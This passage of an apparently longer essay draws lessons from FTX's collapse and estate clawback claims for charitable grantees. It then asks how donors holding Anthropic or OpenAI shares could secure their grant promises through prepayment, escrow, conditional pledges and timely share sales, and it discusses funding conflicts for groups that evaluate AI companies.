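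If a group keeps working after the bankruptcy filing, the gap between the money it has left and the amount it could owe grows. FTX's estate sued Lightcone's fiscal sponsor 18 months after the filing. By then, a prepaid group that had kept working would have $1.33 million left to meet a $6 million claim. A group paid yearly would have run out of the donor's money two months after the filing, but could never owe more than $2 million.

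A settlement might leave the prepaid group better off. If the estate accepted half of each claim, the prepaid group could pay $3 million and keep $1.33 million, while the group paid yearly would owe $1 million it did not have. But an estate has little reason to accept half from a charity with $4.33 million in the bank.

### What nine months allowed

The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so everything it paid or could have deposited for grantees was recent enough for the estate to challenge. Much of the money also belonged to other people. Peter Easton, an accounting expert, traced FTX's spending for the prosecution at Bankman-Fried's trial. When asked about charitable donations, property and investments, he said in almost every case that most of the money had come from customers, according to DL News. Alameda should have been holding $11.3 billion for those customers but had $2.3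 billion in its bank accounts, according to the University of Notre Dame's business school.

Escrow would probably have protected FTX's grantees the least, because a few large accounts holding recent deposits would have been obvious targets for a lawsuit.

Prepayment would have done more than the table suggests, at least for small grantees, because the estate's lawyers judged the smallest grants not worth pursuing. Korbinian Kettnaker left Cambridge because his $158,000 never came. If the fund had paid it all in September, he could at least have chosen whether to spend it. He might have been too afraid of clawback to do so, as 1Day Sooner was with its second grant. But there is little to gain from suing an individual with few assets, and he could have paid his first bill while he took advice.

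Large grantees had less freedom to spend the money they had received. The British half of Effective Ventures was holding £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates when it reported the collapse to its regulator on 19 November 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees quickly ring-fenced this money. They also asked the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which is clearance to deal with property that one suspects is criminal, since doing so without clearance could be an offence. The charity later returned roughly what it had been holding. Having the cash in advance meant it did not need to raise money for the repayment, but the cash did not fund any extra work.

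Some projects at Effective Ventures were in a worse position than the group paid yearly in the example. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, later wrote that in 2022 these projects had spent money the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet sent. In effect, they were spending unrestricted funds that nobody had allotted to them. Effective Ventures had no procedure for a project that ran out of money, and its projects shared two legal entities, so one project's losses could fall on the others.

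It has since set rules on when a project may spend and how much runway it must keep. It also decided to turn its projects into independent organisations, partly because a legal claim over one project's donor involved all of them. A grantee can adopt the rule of not spending a grant before it arrives at almost no cost, and doesn't need the donor's help to do so.

### Would an earlier endowment have survived?

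*Why didn't the FTX Foundation secure its bag?* (2022), a forum post by the founder of CEEALAR, a small charity, argued four days after the bankruptcy filing that the foundation should have had its own assets from the start. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues could have given it shares or cryptocurrency in 2021, and the foundation could have sold them for cash, under a board on which FTX's owners were a minority. The post quoted an interview from shortly before the collapse in which Bankman-Fried was asked whether he had set up an endowment. He answered that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" and that he was not liquid enough for an endowment to make sense.

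One commenter, a professional investor, thought this would have been easy, since shareholders in fast-growing private companies often sold some of their shares to outside investors in 2020 and 2021. The commenter added that a competent finance chief would have warned the foundation about depending on a single company. Another commenter doubted that a founder's agreements with investors would allow such sales. Bankman-Fried evidently managed one, though. According to a Wall Street Journal report linked in the discussion, he cashed out $300 million during FTX's fundraising, nearly twice what the Future Fund had awarded by September 2022.

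If FTX had been honest, an endowment of that size, held in cash or government bonds, could have paid every grant. FTX might well have needed the endowment. One reader of Robinson's account pointed out that ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, lost about three-fifths of its market value in the year to November 2022, so an honest crypto billionaire would probably have been cutting back too.

It is harder to establish whether FTX's founders had any legitimate money to give. FTX's estate alleges that FTX and Alameda may have been insolvent from the beginning and certainly were by early 2021, when the foundation began, according to Fortune's *FTX sues Binance and former CEO Zhao for $1.8 billion* (2024). Caroline Ellison testified that Alameda, which she ran, began taking customers' money well before crypto markets came under strain (Axios' *William MacAskill has re-entered the chat* (2024)).

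CEEALAR's founder had assumed that clawback would cover only the 90 days before the bankruptcy, which would have made a 2021 gift safe, but a commenter corrected this. The two-year federal period began on 11 November 2020, before the foundation existed, so any company money the foundation ever received could have been at risk. An independent board would not have changed that, because the risk depended on whether the company was solvent on the day of the gift and had obtained the money legitimately.

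Someone who turned FTX shares into money in 2021 could face a claim from FTX's estate, which is suing Binance, a rival exchange, to recover such a payment. Binance bought a fifth of FTX in 2019 and sold its holdings back in July 2021 for cryptocurrency worth about $1.76 billion, which Alameda paid. In July 2026 the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Opinion and Order Regarding Defendants' Motions to Dismiss the Complaint* let the estate's claims for that payment go ahead against Binance and its founder, Changpeng Zhao.

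The judge has not yet decided the facts, and at this stage had to take the estate's version as true. In that version, Alameda's debts exceeded its assets by about $2.7 billion just before the sale, and Bankman-Fried told it to take about $1 billion of customers' deposits to help pay. The defendants pointed to FTX's strong market position and success in raising capital, but the judge replied that a secretly insolvent company could have both. Binance denies the estate's claims.

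A foundation that sold its shares back to FTX would have risked the same lawsuit. Selling to outside investors would have been much safer, because the cash would never have belonged to FTX or its customers. Even that money could have been challenged, because the buyers were probably also victims. The US markets regulator, the SEC, alleged that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly misled investors about FTX's finances. A foundation that knew nothing of the fraud might have been able to defend itself against those buyers, but Bankman-Fried could not have. An endowment of shares would therefore have been safer than one of cash from shares he had sold himself.

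Critics of the post objected that the Future Fund's staff stopped paying because they suspected the money came from fraud, and would have had to stop however much of it they held. A commenter who had spent a summer on fraud cases at the Federal Trade Commission expected a judge to freeze any foundation set up to give away FTX's money until the courts had worked out where the money came from. CEEALAR's founder answered that a separate fund would at least have left more for FTX's creditors. That seems right, but it would not have helped a grantee with salaries to pay in December 2022.

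That winter, a grantee could rely only on its own reserves and on funders with no money in FTX. ProPublica kept its reporting team because it had both. A clean endowment might have saved some grants a few years later, and would have saved nearly all of them if FTX had merely lost money.

### Checking where the money came from

In February 2021, before FTX collapsed, the Centre for Effective Altruism announced that it had hired one firm to research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year and another to trace the origin of cryptocurrency gifts, according to a comment on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024). Neither check was well suited to FTX, because Bankman-Fried had no criminal record and tracing cryptocurrency does not help when a gift arrives by bank transfer.

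Effective Ventures now checks everyone who gives or seems likely to give more than $50,000, using a commercial database that draws mainly on legal cases and reports of misconduct. Robinson thinks this check would probably still have missed FTX's fraud, and that finding it would have taken at least a financial audit by experts. Few grantees could afford one. Effective Ventures spent more than $750,000 on legal fees for investigating its own dealings with FTX and for related work, which is more than an eighth of the hypothetical $6 million grant.

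Grantees would have learned more by asking who audited FTX, and whether the audit covered customers' deposits and the trading firm as well as the exchange, than by asking only whether it had been audited. FTX did have auditors, so a yes would have been falsely reassuring. Walton College's *Six Cross-Industry Lessons from the Rise and Fall of FTX* notes that no established firm had audited the company. One of its auditors, Prager Metis, agreed in 2026 to pay almost $11.8 million to people who lost money on the exchange (Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026)).

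Questions about how FTX was run would have been more revealing, and cheaper. MacAskill, who advised the Future Fund, wrote that it would have helped a lot to know that FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. At least one outsider knew about the board. MacLellan (2022), in *Investor Chamath Palihapitiya once advised Sam Bankman-Fried to form a board*, describes how FTX rudely rejected that advice and then raised $1.9 billion without one. A missing board does not prove fraud, but a grantee that learned of it could have decided not to hire staff who would be paid from next year's instalment.

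Grantees could also have asked where the donors got the cash they were giving. A founder may have sold shares, drawn a salary or borrowed from the company. The SEC alleged that customers' money had funded "loans" to Bankman-Fried and other executives, including Gary Wang, a Future Fund donor. If a donor admits the money was borrowed from the company, the grantee can ask where the company got it and why it is lending to its owner. A dishonest donor can lie, but the account that sent the payment is harder to disguise. 1Day Sooner's grant came from North Dimension, a company outside the foundation. A grantee that notices a payment from an unfamiliar company can ask for a written explanation before spending the money.

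Some of the people best placed to vet the donor had ties to it. Two trustees of Effective Ventures' British charity also worked with FTX's philanthropy, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. The Charity Commission found that this made it unclear at times whom they were acting for, although it found no evidence that they had acted against the charity. New trustees did not have to declare possible conflicts until October 2022. A charity in that position could ask a trustee with no link to the donor to vet it.

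Several people had partial warnings about FTX, but nobody was responsible for combining them. Jonas V, a commenter on MacAskill's post, said he had heard that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, including to prop up the price of its own token. In November 2021 he put the chance that customers would lose money at 10 per cent a year. He tried to raise his concerns, but found people busy or worried about sharing sensitive information. Another commenter suspected that they were also reluctant to look closely at a source of so much funding. Grantees of the same large donor could avoid some of these problems by jointly paying an outside accountant to question the donor and share the answers with all of them.

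By March 2022 Jonas V had lowered his estimate to 5 per cent, partly because the venture capital firm Sequoia had invested and FTX had passed an audit. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a default on customers' funds that year at 1.3 per cent. For the group promised $6 million in yearly instalments, a 10 per cent annual chance of collapse would mean an expected loss of about $580,000 in unpaid instalments, and a 1.3 per cent chance would mean about $78,000. Even the higher figure is no reason to refuse $6 million, but it would justify pressing for prepayment or building a reserve. Jonas V had been thinking of hacks and bad investments, and prepayment protects well against both. He had not predicted fraud, and he lost some of his own savings on the exchange.

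## How could funders whose wealth is AI-lab shares adopt these structures?

A donor whose fortune is shares in Anthropic or OpenAI cannot prepay a grant in dollars or fund an escrow account until someone turns some shares into cash. A careful donor would make only conditional promises while the shares are hard to sell, sell enough to cover those promises once the rules allow it, and then prepay the grants or put the money into safe assets. How long the donor has to wait depends on the company.

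### When can holders sell?

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $87.64 on 23 November, their third day of trading. To raise $30 million, a donor would have had to sell about 269,000 shares at the opening price, but about 342,000 at the third day's close.

Most existing Anthropic shareholders have a lock-up of up to 180 days, which ends by 17 May 2027. The co-founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days and ends by 18 November 2027, though they may be able to sell some shares around the 180-day mark. Canelakes reports that the shorter lock-up could end early, after Anthropic publishes its results for the first quarter of 2027, and the longer one after its third-quarter results.

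The final prospectus lets some holders sell much sooner. The table gives the early releases listed in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

| Earliest date for sale | Shares released |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
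| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |

An amended filing from 10 November limited staff's first-day sales to 10 per cent of the group's locked-up securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If the cap applied evenly, an employee with 100,000 shares could have sold 10,000, worth about $876,000 at the third day's close. The releases from December to February probably benefit investors more than staff, because the filing lists them separately and they include Class N shares, a non-voting class that Anthropic says belongs mainly to its strategic business partners.

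Most employees don't seem to be able to avoid the lock-up by giving shares away, since Pollard reports that it restricts gifts as well as sales. Lock-up agreements often allow a gift if the recipient accepts the same restriction, so a donor should check for such a clause. The charity would then be unable to sell until the lock-up ended, even if the price fell.

OpenAI's shareholders cannot yet plan around a listing date. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, but it had not decided when to list and warned that "it may be a while" (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*, 2026). It appears to still be private, and holders of private shares can usually transfer them only with the company's consent, often in a sale the company organises. An OpenAI employee should therefore read their share agreement before promising a charity a donation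 by a particular date.

### What can a donor promise before then?

Suppose an Anthropic co-founder wants to give a research organisation $10 million a year for three years. The co-founder could promise the $30 million on condition that the lock-up ends and the shares are still worth at least a set amount. Both sides can check whether these conditions are met, and the co-founder directly controls neither. A promise to pay "when I sell my shares" would be much weaker, because the co-founder could choose never to sell.

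The promise could also specify a smaller payment if the share price is low. For example, the co-founder might promise the full $30 million if the shares average at least $40 over the ten trading days after the lock-up ends, and otherwise the value of 750,000 shares at the average price. At $83, the co-founder would have to sell about 361,000 shares to pay the $30 million. At $40, they would have to sell all 750,000. If the price fell 70 per cent from $83, to $24.90, the organisation would get about $18.7 million. The co-founder would know the most shares they might have to sell, and the organisation could work out its income at any price.

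A lawyer should check this wording against the lock-up, which may prohibit agreements to transfer shares as well as the transfers themselves. If a private foundation will pay the grant, the foundation should make the pledge itself, because paying the co-founder's binding personal pledge could count as self-dealing.

The organisation should not hire anyone in expectation of the money until it arrives, but it can prepare. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth, according to Pollard. Recipients need mobile phones to receive the transfers, so this year it secured investment to build a supply chain for many more phones, without waiting for Anthropic's employees to give. This kind of preparation costs far less than a larger permanent staff.

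Some grantees need money before the donor can sell their shares. Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* (2025), written when Anthropic was still private, suggests pairing an employee who has shares with another donor who has cash. Manifund, a charity that runs an online funding platform, would arrange the swap. In its example, Alice, an employee, gives Manifund $25,000 of shares, and Anthropic's matching programme raises this to $100,000. Dave, who has been setting aside money for charity, gives Manifund $100,000 in cash. They swap, so Alice can immediately direct the cash to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Dave can direct the proceeds of the shares when Manifund sells them.

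The swap moves the price risk from the grantee to Dave. Since he has already given his money away, a crash would reduce his future grants, not his savings. If the shares rose fivefold, he would have $500,000 to give. By April 2025, however, Manifund had noted that Anthropic was not very interested and was pursuing a different arrangement with donor-advised funds. Most employees would also struggle to donate their shares, the first step in the process, during the current lock-up. A swap might still work for shares that a charity already owns, if the charity is allowed to transfer them.

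Borrowing against the shares would be a worse solution. If a donor borrows $30 million to pay a grant early and the shares then collapse, the grantee has its money but the donor still owes the lender. A donor who does this for several grants could become insolvent, which would put later gifts at risk of clawback.

### From shares to safe assets

Once the co-founder can sell, they could fund the whole $30 million by selling about 361,000 shares at $83 each, which is about 0.15 per cent of the average co-founder's holding of about 241 million. The organisation could receive the $30 million at once, or receive $10 million while the other $20 million goes into an escrow account holding Treasury bills. Funding the balance with government bonds that earn 4 per cent interest and mature just before each remaining payment would reduce the total cost to about $28.9 million, or 348,000 shares.

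Now suppose the co-founder sells only enough shares for the first $10 million and keeps others to cover the rest. At $83, the remaining $20 million is worth about 241,000 shares. If the price falls by 70 per cent before the co-founder sells them, raising $20 million would take about 803,000 shares. Someone with 241 million shares could easily cover the extra 562,000. An employee who had kept only 241,000 would raise $6 million and leave $14 million unpaid.

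Taxes affect whether the founder or the recipient should sell the shares. A Californian founder whose shares cost almost nothing could owe about 37 per cent of the gain in federal and state taxes. Ignoring any deduction for the gift, the founder would have to sell about 575,000 shares at $83 each to raise $30 million after tax. If the founder instead gives the shares to a public charity, such as one that runs a donor-advised fund, the charity can usually sell them without paying tax on the gain. A private foundation pays 1.39 per cent, so it would need to sell only about 5,000 shares more than the 361,000 needed without tax.

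However, the charity must be free to keep the shares. If the founder has already arranged a binding sale, the tax authority may treat the founder as the seller. The founder can instead choose a charity that normally sells donated shares as soon as it receives them, and ask whether the charity or the company limits how many shares the charity can sell. Selling the shares first and giving cash may still suit a charity worried about the founder's debts, because the exemption from some clawback claims could then cover more of the gift.

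Employees also cannot trade while they know important information that the public does not. US rules let them sell anyway under a written plan adopted when they had no such information. The plan fixes the dates, amounts or prices, and a broker carries it out. Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days, and sometimes 120, between adopting a plan and the first sale, while most other employees wait 30. To allow for the longest wait, an officer hoping to sell in mid-May 2027 would need to adopt a plan by mid-January, if the lock-up agreement allows it. A plan also makes it harder for the donor to delay selling in the hope of a better price.

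### A limit on unconditional promises

A funder can turn this sequence into a rule that unconditional promises never exceed the safe assets set aside for them. Safe assets here mean cash, Treasury bills, or bonds that mature when the payments fall due. The funder can use its remaining shares to back conditional promises or keep them for future grants.

For example, a foundation has $80 million in shares, $20 million in cash, and $20 million in unpaid unconditional promises. Before promising another $5 million, it has to sell about 60,000 shares at $83 and set the proceeds aside. If the share price then halves, its new grants will shrink, but it can keep every promise it has made.

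A funder might rely on a large holding of shares instead of adopting one of these structures. If the share price falls by a fraction f, the holding still covers a promise of D dollars if it is worth at least D/(1 − f) today. To cover the promise after an 80 per cent fall, the shares must therefore be worth five times the promise today. The table applies this formula to an unfunded promise of $20 million.

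| Fall in price to survive | Cover needed | Value of shares today | Shares at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | $40 million | 482,000 |
| 70 per cent | 3.3 times | $67 million | 803,000 |
| 80 per cent | 5 times | $100 million | 1.2 million |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | $200 million | 2.4 million |

Shares in successful companies can fall this far. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 per cent between late 1999 and autumn 2001, although the business survived and later made its founder one of the richest people in the world. A donor can be right about a company's prospects and still be unable to pay a grant that falls due while its shares are down.

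Cover also shrinks as the share price falls. A foundation with $100 million in shares and a $20 million promise starts with five times cover. After a 50 per cent fall, it has two and a half times cover, enough to survive a further fall of 60 per cent. To restore five times cover, it would have to sell $12.5 million of shares at half the original price and set the cash aside, leaving $7.5 million of the promise backed by $37.5 million of shares. If it had instead sold $20 million of shares at the start and set that cash aside, the promise would be fully funded and its remaining shares would be worth $40 million after the fall.

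Share cover is less reliable than the formula makes it look, for two further reasons. The donor may have used the same shares to reassure several grantees, so the cover has to be measured against all the donor's promises and debts. The donor may also be unable to sell when a payment is due, because of a lock-up or because they hold inside information. A co-founder with billions of dollars in shares and few commitments can accept these risks, but could also set the money aside at very little cost.

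### Who bears the fall in a promise of shares?

A donor who promises dollars bears any fall in the share price until the money runs out, whereas a grantee who is promised a fixed number of shares bears it from the first day. A donor who promises 241,000 shares keeps the promise by delivering them, whether they are worth $20 million at $83 each, $26.9 million at the opening price of $111.50, or $6 million after a 70 per cent fall from $83.

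The value of much of the giving connected with Anthropic depends on its share price. TechCrunch estimated that the company's fund, the employees' pledged shares and the match on them were worth $156 billion when the price was about $95. Canelakes recalculated that estimate at the third day's closing price and got $144 billion. By contrast, Anthropic has promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on the labour market and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits. Those promises are in dollars and the company has ample cash, so a fall in its shares would not directly reduce them.

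A grantee with a payroll should prefer dollars, but a donor can reasonably want the grantee to share in any gains. The donor could therefore split the grant, replacing a promise of 241,000 shares with $12 million, already set aside in safe assets, and about 96,000 shares. If the share price fell 70 per cent, the grantee would have $14.4 million, compared with $6 million under the shares-only grant. If the price doubled, it would have $28 million. The grantee can budget for salaries using the $12 million and use anything from the shares to expand.

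### When a charity receives the shares

A charity that keeps donated shares has made an investment decision, even if nobody discussed it. If it had received $10 million in cash, it would be unlikely to put it all into one AI company's shares. Selling the shares promptly leaves the charity in the same position as a cash gift would, minus small dealing costs.

A charity's board can adopt a policy of selling donated shares within, say, five trading days of being free to do so, which avoids an argument over each gift. The charity needs a brokerage account before the gift arrives, and it should ask the donor whether any restriction on selling still applies. It should also tell donors about the policy in advance, since some may expect it to hold the shares. The charity should budget only the sale proceeds, because a share price can change a lot between the announcement of a gift and the sale. Anthropic's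 shares fell 21 per cent between their first trade and the close two trading days later.

Anthropic pays its employee match in Class N shares, according to Pollard. These generally convert into ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer, so the share class alone should not prevent a charity from selling.

Anthropic's listing documents include two irrevocable proxies that let its chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote shares belonging to two charities, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). A charity that keeps its shares but gives up the votes still bears the risk of the company's decisions without having a say in them.

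### Groups that assess the company

Holding shares creates a more serious problem for a group that evaluates AI companies. If it owns $10 million of Anthropic shares and publishes a report that lowers their price by 5 per cent, it loses $500,000. Even if its staff ignore the potential loss, readers may doubt a favourable report.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of its models, recommends reviews by independent bodies and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic, Transformer reports. A reviewer holding donated Anthropic shares would seem not to meet that requirement until it sold them. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the development of that version, has observed that the company's employees could become a major source of donations to potential reviewers.

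A group that promptly sells donated shares no longer has a stake in the share price, but it may still hope for another gift from the same people. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes the risk that an AI company's employees could become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee the company. Prepayment reduces the pressure to please these donors until renewal approaches, because a donor who has already paid for three years cannot withhold next year's money after a critical report.

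Some groups avoid the problem by refusing the money. METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. In practice it has generally been stricter and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, has a stricter written policy, which excludes personal donations from all employees of companies developing the most advanced AI. Epoch AI, which tracks AI's capabilities, does take money from large AI companies. As of March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from such companies' employees.

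METR's policy rules out funding from an Anthropic co-founder through any of the structures described here. Routing the money through a donor-advised fund would not change who gave it. The policy reduces METR's income but makes its budget less dependent on Anthropic's share price. A group that accepts such gifts could limit the share of its income they provide, which would make it somewhat less dependent on both the donors and the share price.

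### Why might a donor refuse to sell?

People who sold early have so far missed large gains. Manifund's 2025 example valued Anthropic at $60 billion, and the company listed at about $1.5 trillion, 25 times as much. Even someone who sold at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion would have missed a roughly fourfold rise in the company's value, though each share rose by less because the company issued new ones. Many employees expected a rise like this, and in early 2026 buyers were reportedly struggling to find staff willing to sell.

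A donor who believes the shares will keep rising may conclude that waiting does more good. That could be right for money the donor has not promised to anyone, but the argument is much weaker for a grant that a research group needs to pay salaries. The rule requires the donor to sell only enough shares to cover grants of that kind.

A funder with $100 million in AI-lab shares and $20 million in promised grants can protect those grants by selling $20 million of shares at the start and setting the cash aside. If the shares then double, it has $160 million left after paying the grants, which is 11 per cent less than the $180 million it would have had if it had sold nothing. If the shares fall by 90 per cent, it can still pay the grants in full and has $8 million left. Without the sale, it would have $10 million, enough to pay only half of what it promised.

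Safe assets are worth most to the AI safety field in the years when AI shares do worst. If the shares collapse, many donors will cut back at once, and each remaining dollar will pay for work that might otherwise stop. If Anthropic's shares soar, its other employees and founders will have more to give, and AI safety groups will probably find money easier to raise.

In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio made a related argument for giving sooner in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* In his example, $100,000 would increase funding by 9 per cent that year but by only 1 per cent the next, after the expected new money had arrived. He acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, its listing might take a long time, and its employees might want to fund other things. Anthropic has since listed, but most of the charitable proceeds have not reached grantees, so the argument probably holds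 until at least mid-2027.

Donors may also worry that selling looks like a loss of confidence. That risk depends largely on how much they sell. The co-founders' whole pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, more than the 1.127 billion sold in the listing, and selling them quickly could push the price down sharply. A $30 million grant would require selling only 361,000 shares, about 0.04 per cent of the 857 million that changed hands on the first day. If the seven co-founders each set aside $1 billion, together they would need to sell about 84 million shares, roughly a tenth of the first day's trading, and could spread the sales over several months. Adopting a selling plan in advance and explaining publicly that it funds charitable commitments should also reassure investors.

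Waiting to sell also carries a risk, because other shareholders' sales could lower the price. MarketWatch estimates that about 1.6 billion additional shares could come onto the market in the first 76 days, more than doubling the number available at the listing. EconoTimes reports that Jack Selby, who runs a venture capital firm, warned before the listing that insiders' sales after the lock-ups could contribute to a wider market fall. Investors know the release dates from the prospectus, though, so the price may already reflect the expected sales. A donor who has a grant to fund has little reason to bet on whether the price will fall.

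### Has any funder adopted the rule?

No funder whose wealth is AI-company shares appears to have published a rule capping its unconditional grant commitments at the value of its safe assets. The closest precedent is IFFIm's limit on borrowing against governments' vaccine pledges. At the end of 2025, that limit required pledges worth about 1.3 times the borrowing, so the pledges could lose 24 per cent of their value and still cover the debt. That margin is reasonable for government pledges, but a single company's shares can lose that much in a few weeks.

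Some funders are already making larger commitments in expectation of new wealth. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which finds and funds cost-effective charities, to $1 billion. Pollard reports that Coefficient expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Coefficient's main donors have several sources of wealth, so the commitment may be entirely safe. A funder in that position could help grantees judge the safety of its commitments by publishing, every quarter, the total unconditional promises it has yet to pay and the cash and bonds it has set aside to pay them.
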